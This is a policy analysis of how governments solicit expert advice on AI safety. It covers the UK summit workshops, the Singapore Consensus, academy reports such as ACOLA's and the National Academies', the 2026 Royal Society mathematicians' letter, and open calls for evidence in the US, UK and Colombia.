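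The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) provides a second account of one of the events, the academy's private roundtable with government officials. The academy warned that drawing attention to speculative, long-term risks could undermine public confidence that anyone was dealing with present ones. It drew a lesson from genetically modified crops, where poor public engagement had caused a backlash. It also doubted that a single regulatory approach could fit every sector.

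The government's summary makes similar points to the academy's note about monopolies and public engagement, but has no similar warning about the summit's focus. Someone who read only the summary would learn that participants wanted extra risks considered, but not that an academy's roundtable had questioned the emphasis of the whole event. It is therefore worth letting partner bodies publish their own notes, even when the government plans to combine them.

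### What the workshops changed

The organisers intended the workshops to matter. The British Academy (2023) wrote that its event aimed to feed directly into summit planning. The government used almost the same words and thanked participants for helping to "shape the conversation". None of these statements includes an example of a decision that the workshops changed.

The order of events left workshop participants little room to influence the summit's focus. The UK government (2023) announced its ambitions for the summit on 4 September, more than five weeks before the first partner workshop, and set five objectives before inviting outside views. On 31 October, its introduction to the summit still gave misuse and loss of control as the focus, and left bias, misinformation and job losses mainly to other forums. Participants may have had some effect on the details. In its opening-day announcement,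 which appears in nen.press's *Experts convene for day one of first global AI Safety Summit*, the government promised discussions of election disruption and the erosion of social trust. These subjects match what participants had raised, though the government's own risk paper also covered social harms.

The events most plausibly influenced policy through a request for better evidence. Officials concluded from them that a synthesis of the global evidence on AI risks would be of "significant benefit" and that Britain was well placed to lead it. According to DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, governments at the summit launched a "State of Science" report, which became the International AI Safety Report.

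But the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had already proposed a global expert panel before the summary. Computer Weekly reported that he did so in a speech on 26 October, using the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the model. The government had set the first of its five objectives, a shared understanding of frontier risks, even earlier. The officials also based their conclusion only partly on direct requests, and inferred the rest from how widely participants' views differed and how often people admitted to being unsure. The British Academy's note contains no request for a global synthesis.

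Officials who attended the first three partner events could have passed the idea to Sunak's office before his speech, but only internal papers could show whether they did. On the public record, the request coincided with a plan the government was already making and gave it support. A government that wants to claim more influence for its workshops could publish the agenda from before and after them and mark which changes came from participants.

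In the British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, Britain's four national academies welcomed the progress made at the summit.

### The people who were not invited

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter, which Cantwell-Corn (2023) describes in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories objected that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI and had involved civil society only selectively. They also said the summit dwelt on remote dangers from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules, while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms.

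Some of the signatories had experience in AI policy. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had led another of the government's advisory boards.

The government argued that a summit of around 100 people could hold a focused discussion and a much larger one could not. It also said that other international bodies and its own domestic programme were already dealing with the wider harms, and that the 24 events let more people give their views. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, had also hosted a roundtable with civil society groups. The government's argument is reasonable for a first conversation that included China, the United States and the main AI companies.

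It doesn't explain who received the seats, however. The list of confirmed attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 46 organisations under academia and civil society, compared with 40 that are mostly companies. Two of the 46, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, also signed the letter. These numbers make it hard to support the claim that big technology companies dominated the summit, though they don't measure influence. But the list includes no trade unions. The UK government could have included one, since it later put attendance at approximately 150, about 50% more than it had planned.

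The disagreement was mainly about which question the summit should address. Unions have little special knowledge of whether terrorists could misuse the next frontier model, but they know things that laboratories don't about making AI safe for the people who live with it. The government chose the narrower question, about misuse, in private and then selected people who could answer it. Workplace issues were covered at separate events, such as an open panel on AI and good work that the British Academy co-hosted on the day of the letter. An official planning a workshop can avoid some of this disagreement by showing the draft question to likely critics before sending invitations.

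### Singapore's negotiated text

In 2025, Singapore's government instead had participants work on a common document. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a committee of eight researchers wrote a consultation draft based on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from bodies such as AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending a conference on 26 April, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it. After several rounds of written and spoken comments, the organisers published the result on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting.

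The contributors appear by name and affiliation, with a note that they spoke for themselves and not their employers. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Chinese university researchers, and people from several government AI institutes. Readers can check who took part, which they could not do for the British Academy's roundtable.

Starting from a draft saves time, but it also anchors the discussion. The final text is a synthesis of points of "broad consensus", but the description of the process doesn't define how broad the consensus had to be or list the objections the drafters overruled. Max Tegmark, who sat on the drafting committee, told Euronews (2025) that the previous AI summit, in Paris, had wrongly suggested that people disagreed about AI safety, and praised Singapore for showing the opposite. A conference that aims to show agreement will probably find it,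 and the organisers made this easier by limiting the subject to technical research and leaving out policy, where the participants' governments and employers differ most.

Singapore repeated the exercise in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) revised the first edition because misuse and accidents had increased. The first edition had treated society's ability to withstand AI failures as part of controlling AI systems, and the second made it a separate field of research.

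The new edition is also more useful to ministries, because it sorts the research priorities by policy problem. On child safety, for example, the contributors think the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards, so another research programme is probably not the first thing for a minister to fund. On biological weapons, by contrast, they want more studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker.

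A companion report deals with AI agents, systems that act on their own with little supervision. Its writers compared developers' documents and research papers with laws and standards to find safety principles that several bodies had adopted independently. They identified ten, such as giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. They call the findings exploratory and warn that developers and countries agree less about agents than about better-known risks. When several companies adopt the same practice, that shows it is feasible and popular, but it may still not work.

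| Record | Participants | Sources cited | Treatment of disagreement | Time from meeting to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Academy note, 2023 | Described by discipline | None | One list of themes | Under 3 weeks |
| UK government summary, 2023 | Partner bodies named | None for participants' claims | Differing views, without names or numbers | 6 days after the last partner event |
| Song and colleagues, 2025 | Named, with affiliations | Extensive | Points of broad consensus | 12 days |
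| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Named, with affiliations | More than 270 in the main report | Points of broad consensus, plus open problems | 6 to 10 weeks |

The Singapore texts are much easier to check than the British ones, and their claims come with references. The British summary better preserves odd or unpopular remarks, since nobody had to agree to them. Neither format shows a minister how many experts took each side of a dispute. Collecting each expert's estimates privately would have shown this with little extra effort.

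Evidence of the Consensus's influence comes mostly from its host. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) reported in its *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* that other governments had acknowledged the 2025 text as important. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from the Singaporean agency that helped to write the text called it a "living document" and hoped that governments would use it as a research roadmap. The most concrete sign is in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026), in which the digital minister welcomed offers to fund the research projects that the Consensus had prioritised, but named neither the funders nor the amounts.

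## Commissioning an academy or learned society

Most workshop records give a minister the participants' opinions without any check on whether they were right. A government that wants the answer checked can commission a report from an academy. The report's authors have to cite their evidence and usually have to defend their draft against criticism from other specialists.

An academy can often find the right authors faster than a ministry. It has already elected many of a country's leading scholars as members, and some of them will do unpaid work for it that they would refuse to do for a government department. Several academies can also work together, so that one report covers computer science, law and the study of how people use technology. Since the authors don't owe their jobs to the minister, they can more easily give an unwelcome answer.

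Commissioning an academy takes time, and officials can't control the answer to the question they set. The academy may tell them that nobody has a good one. The government also remains responsible for the decision. In *Anniversary Day Address 2025 from President of the Royal Society, Adrian Smith* (2025), the outgoing president recalled objecting to ministers' claim in the pandemic that they were "just following the science". He thought they were using science as a "magic shield" when the real task was dealing with uncertainty.

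### From the question to the published report

The government first writes terms of reference, which state the question, the deadline, what is out of scope and whether the authors may recommend policies. The last point is easy to forget. If the government asks only "What are the risks of AI models that design proteins?", the authors may reasonably present evidence and say nothing about whether to license such models.

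The government and the academy agree on funding, which shouldn't depend on the findings. The academy picks the authors, checks them for conflicts of interest and sends their draft to reviewers who had no part in writing it. The government and the academy should set the publication date at the start, so that a minister can't quietly shelve an awkward report.

The United States has put some of these safeguards into law. Its National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private bodies that advise the government, usually under contract. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, an agency may not use the advice of an academy committee that the agency managed or controlled. The academies must publish the names and biographies of committee members and invite comments on them. A member may have a relevant conflict of interest only if it is unavoidable and the academies disclose it.

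Committee members hear evidence mostly in public and deliberate in private. Outside reviewers, who stay anonymous to the committee until publication, then criticise the draft, and the committee has to respond to their comments. The agency that paid for the study doesn't edit the text.

Conflict-of-interest checks are especially awkward for AI because an academy that excludes everyone with ties to an AI company also excludes most people who have worked with unreleased models. A sensible compromise is to let company researchers give evidence in public sessions and answer questions from the committee that writes the conclusions, but not serve on it.

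### Australia's report in under two months

Australian minister Ed Husic asked for the academies' report on generative AI in February 2023, and ACOLA, their joint council, delivered it in March. *Generative AI Rapid Research Information Report* (Bell, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) answered questions about the opportunities and risks that large language models and similar systems would bring over the next two, five and ten years, and about the strategies other advanced economies had adopted since the launch of models like ChatGPT.

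Neither question was about what Australia should do. This probably helped the authors finish quickly, because they didn't have to agree on a policy. The government could also publish the answers without having to accept or reject any recommendations.

Genevieve Bell, Jean Burgess, Julian Thomas and Shazia Sadiq led the writing of the report. ACOLA also brought in contributions from the academies for science, the humanities, and technological sciences and engineering. ACOLA's *Learned Academies deliver Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI* (2023) credits "many contributing experts" and lists three of the four lead authors as fellows of the humanities academy and two as fellows of the engineering academy (Bell belonged to both). This mix suited a report on how a new technology would spread through society, but was less suited to judging whether a frontier model is safe.

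Thomas and Burgess also led the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. The government later cited the centre's submission alongside the academies' report, so it heard partly from the same people twice. This is hard to avoid in a country with a small research community.

The report mentions OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March and the Chinese company Baidu's release of Ernie Bot on 16 March, so the authors were still updating the text in the second half of the month, very close to the deadline. The web pages presenting the report don't mention peer review, and the timetable left time for only a quick review.

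ACOLA's *Rapid Response Information Report* said that the speed of innovation, the amount of investment and the lack of technical information made it "almost impossible" to forecast opportunities accurately over the next decade. Known risks were clearer, but some emerging ones were also hard to forecast. Much of the work was happening inside a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, which published little about how they developed and deployed their models. The ten-year part of the first question therefore had no reliable answer, though it is still useful for a minister to learn this within weeks.

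ACOLA was less careful in its June press statement, which said "we know" that emerging technologies, including AI, "will create more jobs than any lost". Its own report had just explained why such forecasts were unreliable. An official should quote the report and treat the press statement as publicity.

Academies may be able to work faster with AI tools. The Australian Academy of Science's *Is Australian science ready for AI?* (2025) suggests using them to search and summarise research, translate foreign papers and keep "living" reviews up to date. The academy warned that the tools couldn't yet weigh evidence as well as a human expert, and that nobody had written guidelines on using AI in science advice. The report's view of the technology may already be out of date, since most of its sources date from 2023 and 2024. But better models won't remove two of the obstacles it lists, journal paywalls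 and rules about confidential information.

### The American study of AI and biology

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave the US Defense Department 120 days to commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity. The department had to ask the academies how AI could increase or reduce biological risks, and what to do about government-held biological data that could train dangerous models. A committee of outside specialists wrote the consensus study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, which the academies published in March 2025, more than 16 months after the order.

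The committee concentrated on AI tools trained on biological data, such as those that design proteins, and paid less attention to general chatbots. It found that such tools could already design fairly simple biological molecules, including toxins, but not a new virus from scratch. Anyone with a harmful design would still have to make it in a laboratory, which remained difficult. The committee also found that researchers lacked the data to train a model that could predict which genetic changes would make a virus more dangerous. It advised the government to watch for such datasets and to reassess the risk if they appeared.

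The committee's report is more useful to a ministry than Australia's broad survey, because the committee separated things that people often lump together as "AI bioweapons" and said what would change its mind. The report also had a good chance of being right, because specialists had criticised it before publication.

But both AI and politics can change a lot in 16 months. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, which had led to the study, on 20 January 2025, before the study was published. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. The researchers had started from a known virus, and their results don't show that AI can design a new human pathogen. Still, an official who remembered only that AI "can't design viruses" would have been out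 of date within six months, while the advice to watch for particular datasets held up better.

Other studies have taken even longer. Congress called for a National Academies study of AI and the workforce in a law that took effect in January 2021. The study appeared in November 2024, and ChatGPT was released in between. Funding and contracts may account for part of such delays, so a government in a hurry should settle both before the committee is due to start.

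The National Academies also publish workshop proceedings, which people can easily mistake for consensus reports. A planning committee organises the workshop, and a writer summarises what the speakers said. Reviewers check the summary, but the academies don't endorse the opinions in it, so a recommendation that an official attributes to the National Academies after reading proceedings may be the view of a single speaker. A consensus report contains conclusions that the whole committee has agreed on, often with recommendations, and represents the academies' position on the question they accepted.

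The National Academy of Sciences' *2024 US UK Forum on Science in the Age of AI* (2025) is a similar record of a meeting. Researchers from both countries met at the Royal Society in London on 11 and 12 June 2024 to discuss AI in research, including whether others could reproduce the results. The organisers didn't design the forum to reach conclusions, and the views in the summary belong to the speakers. Officials can use such a record to find people and arguments, but not to settle a dispute.

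For urgent questions, the National Academies also offer a "rapid expert consultation", a short paper by named specialists on a narrow subject. They used this format during the Covid-19 pandemic. The paper goes through internal review and contains no policy recommendations. Australia commissioned something similar in 2023, and this format would suit many AI questions better than a full study.

### The European Union's two-stage route

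The European Commission divides the work between two groups in its Scientific Advice Mechanism. SAPEA, a consortium of European academy networks, gathers scholars to review the evidence and set out possible policies. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, a small panel of senior scientists appointed by the Commission, then uses the review to write recommendations. The Commission funds SAPEA, but the academies choose the authors and organise the peer review.

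The mechanism produced its main advice on AI in about nine months, between mid-2023 and April 2024. The Commission asked how it could accelerate the responsible uptake of AI in science. SAPEA's working group reviewed the research, consulted other experts and sent its draft to reviewers. The advisers published their opinion alongside the group's review. Their recommendations included a European institute for AI in science, spread over several sites, that would give researchers computing power and data. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot of a similar body, called RAISE.

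Separating evidence from recommendations lets readers accept the science while rejecting the advice, but it doesn't correct a slanted question. When the Commission asked how to "accelerate" uptake, it had already decided that faster uptake was desirable. A scholar who disagreed could only argue about what "responsible" uptake meant.

| Report | Time taken | Who wrote it | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
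| Australian academies, generative AI | Under 2 months from request to delivery | Four lead authors with contributors | Neither question asked for any |
| US National Academies, AI and biology | More than 16 months from order to publication | One appointed committee | From the same committee |
| European Union, AI in science | About 9 months | Academies' working group, then the Commission's advisers | From the advisers |

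### Advice that nobody commissioned

Academies also advise governments that haven't asked. They can then choose their own question, but no official has promised to read the answer.

After the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British Academy, the Royal Society, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences issued a joint statement calling for action on both the immediate effects of AI and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk" (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future). They gave more weight to the immediate effects, saying that these "must be addressed" even though the longer-term risks were important. They also wanted all disciplines to work together and the public to take part from the start.

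Almost any fellow could have signed the statement, which contains no probabilities, no law that the academies would support and no guidance on what a government should do if the two kinds of risk compete for money. Four institutions covering medicine, engineering, science and the humanities probably could not have agreed quickly on anything stronger. The statement could remind ministers of present harms, but it gave them little help in choosing a policy.

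An academy can be more specific if it does the research first. For the Royal Society's *Science in the age of AI*, an expert working group led by the engineer Alison Noble drew on activities with more than 100 scientists. The Society also used a historical review of disruptive technologies and a study of AI patents. The research took far longer than writing a statement, and it covered the use of AI in research, which fellows know at first hand.

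### The letter of 16 September 2026

On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who were fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. In *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and what it meant for humanity and civilisation, and said that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. They wanted the Society to declare the pace of development an "emergency", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). By the next day, almost 200 researchers had signed a separate page of support, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026).

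The Society's most visible response was a conference. It hastily called the meeting in late October, and more than 300 people attended in person and 700 online, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). Luckhurst wrote in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (2026) that it was unclear whether the signatories had a conference in mind.

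In early October, OpenAI published solutions to 377 open mathematical problems, which it had obtained with models that the public couldn't use. Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) reports that mathematicians then met because they feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would control access to such discoveries. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, contrasted the companies with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where a research board advised by scientific committees decides who may use the main collider. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London pointed out that no institution in Romania, her native country, could apply to a new fund that gives researchers access to the models.

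These are good questions for a government, and mathematicians are well placed to answer them, but they concern who benefits from AI. The September letter was about whether the development of AI threatens civilisation. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for further talks with the companies. Nurse may also have replied to the signatories in private. When Burnham called on 30 November for humans to keep control of AI, 10 Downing Street cited the letter from AISI's directors.

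### Speaking for a divided fellowship

The 42 signatories made up a little over 2% of the Royal Society's roughly 1,800 fellows and foreign members. Only a survey could show whether the rest agree, disagree or have no opinion. The division was already visible when the Royal Society wrote about the 2023 summit. It acknowledged that some of its fellows had raised the alarm about existential risk, but described the risks in the news as ones that "may, or may not, emerge".

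Mathematicians gave governments different messages about AI in 2026. In June, more than 150 professors backed the Leiden Declaration, which warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities, as The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reported. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", a declaration that more than 7,000 people signed within a week. *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agreed that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding but predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, explained on his own blog why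 he hadn't signed.

If the Society had declared an emergency, it would have used the reputation of all its fellows to support a view that some of them probably reject. It might also have found ministers harder to persuade the next time, especially if the danger didn't appear. Declaring an emergency also goes beyond science, because it implies that a government should put the problem ahead of others.

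But an academy that waits for agreement may warn too late. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) defends the principle that the greater the possible damage, the less evidence anyone should need before taking a risk seriously. On this view, the Society should take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously if enough competent fellows consider it a real possibility, even if most don't believe it will happen. Their judgment is a good reason to investigate early and tell ministers about the possibility, but it can't show which response is worth the cost, since an expensive one could also be a mistake.

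Scholarly bodies take positions on disputed subjects. The International Mathematical Union, for example, endorsed the Leiden Declaration, which deals with the responsible use of AI in mathematics. Sixteen academics wrote the declaration, with extensive feedback from other mathematicians, according to Wadham College's *The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics is published* (2026). The union clearly has a role in that subject, but it would have a weaker claim to speak about human extinction.

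Academies and their fellows can also speak without claiming to represent every member. In the Royal Society's *Letter to the Prime Minister* (2025), named fellows, including Smith and Nurse, criticised a review of the school curriculum. They wrote "as Fellows of the Royal Society", so readers could see whose opinion it was. For AI, the Society could appoint a committee that includes sceptics, ask it a narrow question and publish its disagreements. A minister would learn more from "eleven of our fifteen members think this likely, and here is why four don't" than from a unanimous text that avoids the subject.

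Counting signatures on an open letter is a poor substitute for finding out what an academy's fellows think. *An open letter to the President of the Royal Society* (Occam's Typewriter, 2025) criticised the Society for not acting over the conduct of Elon Musk, one of its fellows, and 3,494 people signed it. The organiser had invited scientists anywhere in the world to sign, so the total showed how strongly many scientists felt but not what the fellowship thought. The almost 200 signatures on the AI letter have the same limitation.

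### What mathematicians know about AI risk

Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, argued for listening to the signatories when he presented their letter on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. People often dismiss warnings about AI as company hype, but Green (2026) replied in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, can see the speed of development independently and should be very worried by it.

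This argument is strong but limited. Somebody who has worked on a problem for years can tell whether a solution is new and difficult without relying on the developer's test scores. New evidence also appeared between the Leiden Declaration in June and the letter in September. In July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, after a weekend of work with AI. A month later came a major advance on Hadamard matrices, with no indication of how anyone had achieved it. The mathematician Geordie Williamson gave both examples, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported. A mathematician who was sceptical in June could reasonably have been alarmed by September.

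Later events support the signatories' view of the pace of progress. In November Anthropic announced an AI-assisted solution to the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 160 years. The solution consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for checking proofs, and specialists were still trying to understand it. Mathematicians therefore have early experience of a problem that worries safety researchers, in which AI produces work faster than people can follow it.

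But the letter is about the future of humanity, and AI's progress in mathematics would endanger that only if several other things also happened. The progress would have to carry over to abilities that can do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. The systems would have to act against people's wishes or be misused, and existing safeguards would have to fail. Security specialists, biologists, AI safety researchers and political scientists know more about these steps than most mathematicians do. A Fields Medal is excellent evidence of mathematical ability, but not of skill in forecasting how companies and governments will behave.

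Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. A larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human intentions. The figure for existential risk was similar in universities and industry, so commercial interests probably don't explain why it is low. But respondents were asked only about their greatest worry, and someone who named fraud or unemployment might still think extinction possible.

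Five days after the letter, members of a United Nations scientific panel on AI criticised the apocalyptic language that some people in the industry were using. One of them, Joelle Barral, is a Google DeepMind executive with an obvious interest in calmer language. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, doesn't have that interest, and he has warned about serious AI risks himself. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, he asked scientists to distinguish what they know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, and said that shouting invites others to shout back.

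The signatories' independence from AI companies made them more credible, but it also meant the group lacked some expertise. Tao, a foreign member of the Society, supported the letter but couldn't sign it because he had collaborated with the AI industry. He presumably learned things about the models from that work that many of the signatories don't know.

A government that receives a letter like this could respond by commissioning a report. It might ask the Society how much AI has improved at research mathematics in the past year, and how well that progress predicts progress in computer security or biology. The signatories could help answer the first question, but the Society would have to recruit other specialists for the second. Australia's academies delivered a broader report in under two months.

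## Issuing an open call for evidence

A ministry must know which academy to ask before it can commission one, whereas an open call may bring in people no academy would have suggested, such as a doctoral student or a hospital engineer. But the ministry gives up control over who replies. It also has to prepare more carefully than it would for a meeting, because people who misunderstand a written question can't easily ask what it meant.

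### What binds the government

In the United States, an agency's duties depend on whether it is making a binding rule. From 1935 agencies announced their decisions in the Federal Register, but Aaronson and Moreno point out that this communication was one-way. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 let the public comment on a rule before it takes effect. Courts expect the agency to answer every significant comment, and they can strike down the rule if the agency doesn't. But the Act exempts general statements of policy and guidance on what existing rules mean, so an agency can publish voluntary safety advice for AI developers without inviting comments.

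An agency that issues a request for information (RFI) hasn't proposed anything, so it doesn't have to answer the comments or ever write a rule. In 2024, for example, the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, asked about open model weights because President Biden had ordered it to gather comments for a nonbinding report.

British law has no general duty to consult. A duty can arise because an Act of Parliament requires consultation, because the government promised it or has always done it, or occasionally because skipping it would be conspicuously unfair. Once a public body does consult, it has to do so properly, even if it was free not to. The courts apply four tests from a 1985 case, *Gunning*, about school closures in the London borough of Brent:

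1. The government must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently.
3. It must allow adequate time.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account.

A minister who signed a contract with a testing company and then asked for views on compulsory model testing would probably fail the first test. If she published the plan but withheld the study it was based on, she might fail the second.

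In 2007, Greenpeace won a court case against the British government over its consultation on nuclear power. The government had promised "the fullest public consultation" before deciding whether to build new nuclear power stations, but decided in favour after a single round. The judge found that the consultation document looked like an early paper on the issues, so readers would have expected a later chance to comment on an actual proposal. The ruling didn't prevent the government from choosing the same policy, and it approved new nuclear power in January 2008 after consulting again.

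The Cabinet Office's consultation principles, last revised in 2018, set out good practice but have no legal force. Departments should consult for a proportionate time, allow for holidays and generally avoid launching during election campaigns. They should also publish a response within 12 weeks or explain the delay.

| Route | Needs a proposal? | Must the government answer? | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
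| US proposed rule | Yes | Yes, if a comment is significant | No minimum in the 1946 Act, but a 1993 executive order recommends 60 days in most cases |
| US request for information | No | No | The agency decides |
| UK formal consultation | Yes | It must consider responses, and guidance asks it to publish a reply | "Adequate" for the circumstances |
| UK call for evidence | No | Not usually, unless it has promised to | The department decides |

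Researchers who answer a request for information or a call for evidence have little legal protection if the government ignores them, so they depend on how well officials design the call.

### Designing the call

The NTIA asked 52 sub-questions, and Aaronson and Moreno found that some respondents seemed confused by the details and the number of questions. An academic who spent half an hour on each would need 26 hours, and most of her answers would fall outside her field. Officials can avoid these problems by saying which three or four answers matter most and who is likely to have them.

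Governments can also ask for experiences instead of opinions. In July 2026, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) opened a call on data regulation and AI. *An open call for evidence on UK data regulation and AI* (Crick, 2026) explained that the department wanted practical examples of what people had managed to do, what they had wanted to do but couldn't, and why. Respondents could choose among five themes, and a single worked example on one theme was enough. For AI safety, an equivalent question might be "Describe a safety test that gave you a misleading result, and how you found out." This would help filter out people who have never run such a test, because they will find the question hard to answer.

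**Background material.** A call should include the evidence officials already have, including evidence against their idea. The material in DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) was detailed but one-sided. The department was considering a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which companies could sell AI products while regulators relaxed some rules. It cited estimates that sandboxes bring products to market 40% faster and that participating companies attract 6.6 times more investment. It also reported that 60% of businesses answering an earlier call considered regulation a barrier to adopting AI. Since those businesses had chosen to reply, the figure is weak evidence about businesses in general.

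DSIT asked about advantages and disadvantages in separate questions, which made it easier for critics to answer. It also described two ways of running the lab, one central and one led by regulators, and asked which laws it should never relax. The document was close to a proposal, although DSIT labelled it a call for evidence.

Four weeks may be enough time to respond to a narrow question if it goes to specialists who already know it is coming. A broad call that includes people the government doesn't usually consult probably needs eight weeks or more. Officials should count working weeks, because holidays can take up half of a response period that looks generous on the calendar.

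**Publicity.** A call published on a government website mostly reaches people who check such sites. Crick lists groups that ministries tend to miss, including small organisations, staff of devolved public services and individuals who have dealt with automated decisions. He also values independent researchers because industry submissions seldom contain evidence on fairness, accuracy or long-term effects. Officials could send a safety call to the heads of research groups and ask each to forward it to one person the ministry is unlikely to know.

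Some of the most useful evidence on AI safety is dangerous to publish. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards shouldn't put the instructions in a public submission, and a company may not want competitors to read about its accidents. DSIT told respondents to the Growth Lab call that they could ask for confidentiality but that it couldn't guarantee this, because freedom of information law might force disclosure. It also said it would disregard automatic confidentiality notices in emails. The warning about disclosure was honest, but it probably discourages the people with the most sensitive evidence. A ministry could publish a general version of each submission and have dangerous details sent to a government AI institute with secure systems.

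DSIT asked respondents whether they were replying for an organisation and, if so, its type, size and sector. One option was "a research organisation, university or think tank", which would cover both a computer science department and a lobbying group that calls itself an institute. None of these introductory questions was about funding. A better form would ask respondents who paid for the research they cite and whether an AI company has paid them in the past three years.

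American agencies have less freedom to require information about commenters. Under the rules for the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs clearance from the White House budget office for a general request for comments if it makes people provide information about themselves, beyond who they are, before it will fully consider their comments. Without clearance, an agency can still ask commenters about their funding, but it can't require an answer.

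### The American and Colombian calls

Aaronson and Moreno wrote their three-country study for CIGI, a Canadian think tank, as the third in a series of four. They chose the countries partly because the governments had published the comments they received. They asked how and when each government approached the public, what background it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad range of people, who replied, and whether it showed that it had used the replies. They listed all the respondents whose comments were public, grouped them by how they described themselves, and placed each government on the IAP2 participation scale, to which they had added two steps.

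The NTIA had plenty of time to find respondents. Biden issued his order on 30 October 2023, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, announced the call in a speech on 13 December, and the agency opened it on 20 February 2024. People could comment online, by post or by telephone. But Aaronson and Moreno found little sign of outreach beyond the official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks. The agency did not publicise any roundtables or work with civil society groups to promote the call.

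Colombia's science ministry announced its AI roadmap in August 2023 but released the draft only two days before the consultation opened. It didn't attach the draft to the call, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry promoted the consultation on social media on 1 February, when five days remained. The consultation form asked for respondents' ethnicity, sex and disability status, and focused so much on individuals that Aaronson and Moreno couldn't reliably connect comments to organisations.

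| Respondents | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 1 |
| Universities, research institutes and think tanks | 25 | 42 |
| Companies (in Colombia, the private sector and unions) | 30 | 18 |
| Non-profit and civil society groups | 17 | 3 |
| Business associations | 9 | – |
| Government bodies and staff | 0 | 8 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 326 | 73 |

These columns can't show which call reached more researchers, because Colombia's ministry asked people which sector they worked in, while academics who wrote to the NTIA in their own names probably count as individuals, as in the Australian data. Of the 241 individuals in the American data, 81 were anonymous, and some of those gave only an occupation, such as "systems engineer".

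Colombia's respondents also had uneven expertise. Almost 80% claimed expertise in education, research and innovation, but only 14 people (19.2%) claimed any in privacy, cybersecurity or defence.

Aaronson and Moreno cite how each government handled the comments as evidence that it was unresponsive. On 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period ended, Davidson told an audience that the NTIA had "listened to concerns". In its July report, the agency acknowledged the comments but, according to the study, didn't show how they had influenced the report. Colombia's ministry published its final roadmap on 12 February, six days after the consultation closed. The ministry claimed that citizens' comments had improved the text, yet the final version kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes. When Moreno wrote to the ministry in 2025, it replied that its technical team had carefully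 analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but it gave no example.

The ministry could read 73 responses in six days, but it had very little time to reconsider a national roadmap. It had also consulted academics and industry leaders before the draft, so it may have already settled the main choices, in which case the public call came too late to change much.

### How far the study can be trusted

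The study documents well what governments did in public. Other people can check the dates, the missing draft and the lack of an explanation. The study's broader conclusion, that officials aren't listening, is harder to support.

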